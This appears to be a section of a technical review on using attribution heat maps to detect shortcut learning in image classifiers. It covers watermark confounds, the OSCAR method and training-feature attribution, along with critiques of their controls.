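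Suppose a pixel on an animal's fur has a brightness of 2 for dogs and 1 for cats, and a watermark adds 3 to that brightness in a random half of the images. The pixel's value is then 2 or 5 for dogs and 1 or 4 for cats, so no threshold separates them. A second pixel, on a plain part of the background, is 3 with the watermark and 0 without it. Its value doesn't depend on the animal, but subtracting it from the first pixel's value gives the fur's original brightness.

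A good model relies on the second pixel, because changing that pixel alone would change the answer. A heat map that highlights the pixel therefore correctly shows what the model relies on, but someone searching for shortcuts might mistake the pixel for one and remove it. Clark and colleagues point out that heat maps can't distinguish a shortcut from a feature the model needs.

Suppression doesn't seem to explain the paper's own results. Only the balanced and confounded networks could have learned to subtract the watermark, but the watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without it.

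### What absolute values leave out

Integrated gradients and LRP give each pixel a signed score, which is positive if the pixel raises the class score and negative if it lowers it. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before averaging because they wanted to measure importance in general, not evidence for a particular class.

Summing absolute scores could hide the difference the test was meant to detect between confounded and balanced networks. The watermark should mostly favour "dog" in a confounded network, while its effects may largely cancel in a balanced one. Suppose ten watermark pixels each score +1 for "dog" in the confounded network, while in the balanced network five score +1 and five score −1. The signed totals are 10 and 0, but the absolute total is 10 in both.

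The study therefore shows that unsigned maps are a poor way to tell a shortcut from a harmless watermark, but it doesn't show that signed maps would fail too. Signed totals are especially meaningful for integrated gradients, because the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. Researchers could compare the watermark's signed total with the change in output when they add the watermark.

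### Comparing maps between models

A watermark is equally conspicuous whichever network processes the image, so comparing several networks' maps of the same images should remove much of the effect of salience. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, do this with a method called OSCAR, which tests whether a model relies on a known attribute, such as a patient's sex. It needs the model under test, a reference model trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, and a third model trained to predict the attribute. It has four steps:

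1. Make a heat map from each model for every test image, divide it into regions and rank the regions by average importance.
2. Take each region's median rank over all images, which gives one profile per model.
3. Use regression to remove whatever the reference profile predicts from the profiles of the tested model and the attribute model.
4. Calculate the correlation between what remains of the two profiles.

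A high correlation means the tested model differs from the reference in the same regions as the attribute model. For models trained on strongly biased faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

Achara and colleagues also varied the strength of the bias, and found that OSCAR tracked the shortcut but a linear probe did not. In the most biased sets of faces, hair colour matched gender in 99.5% of images. As they raised the share of exceptions to 40%, OSCAR's correlation fell below zero for faces and to around zero for chest X-rays, and accuracy on the worst group improved. The probe could decode gender from the face models almost equally well throughout. With ResNet-50, its AUC was 0.982 for the most biased model and 0.972 for a balanced one.

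Varying the share of exceptions in the training data is a useful graded control, though models trained on 40% exceptions may still use the attribute a little. A second reference model, trained from a different starting point, would be a cleaner negative control. The significance tests are less convincing because they shuffle the regions as if they were independent. But the main experiments use Grad-CAM, which stretches a coarse map from the network's last layers over the whole image, so neighbouring regions nearly always have similar scores.

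An intervention partly supports the locations that OSCAR finds. The researchers weakened the ResNet-50's internal features in the shortcut regions and strengthened them in the task regions. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of faces rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but stayed at about 21% when they shifted the same map to the wrong places. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with another network it fell slightly.

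OSCAR's averages can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the comparison separately for each image and sorts the resulting maps into groups, usually eight, by recurring pattern. It then uses the groups' error rates to choose a fifth of the held-out images for inspection. These images contained well over a fifth of the errors.

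Masking the suspected regions had mixed results. In a transformer that read chest X-rays, using the group's shortcut map to mask an eighth of each image narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups by 7.3 points, while random masks widened it by 23.2 points. In tissue images from several hospitals, masking the shortcut regions widened the gap by 7.9 to 9.7 points.

Random masks and shuffled maps are controls that test whether the chosen regions matter more than others, but they don't measure how often the method reports a shortcut that isn't there. All the audited models were trained on biased data, and the grouping step returns as many patterns as the user requests, even if the model has no shortcut. Running the method on a model trained without that bias would show what the patterns look like when there is no shortcut to find.

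### Tracing a prediction to part of a training image

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, draw the heat map on a training image instead of the test image. They first measure how similarly the two images would change the network's weights θ, using the gradients of their errors L:

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

The map then shows how much S changes with each pixel of the training image. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when the test image showed a dog.

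In principle, this can show where a network picked up a shortcut. Bacha and George report that it revealed small-patch shortcuts that ordinary heat maps missed. They also checked the maps by masking parts of training images and retraining the network, which can show whether the highlighted parts affected what the network learned. To measure false alarms, researchers would also need networks trained on images in which the same patch appears equally often in every class.
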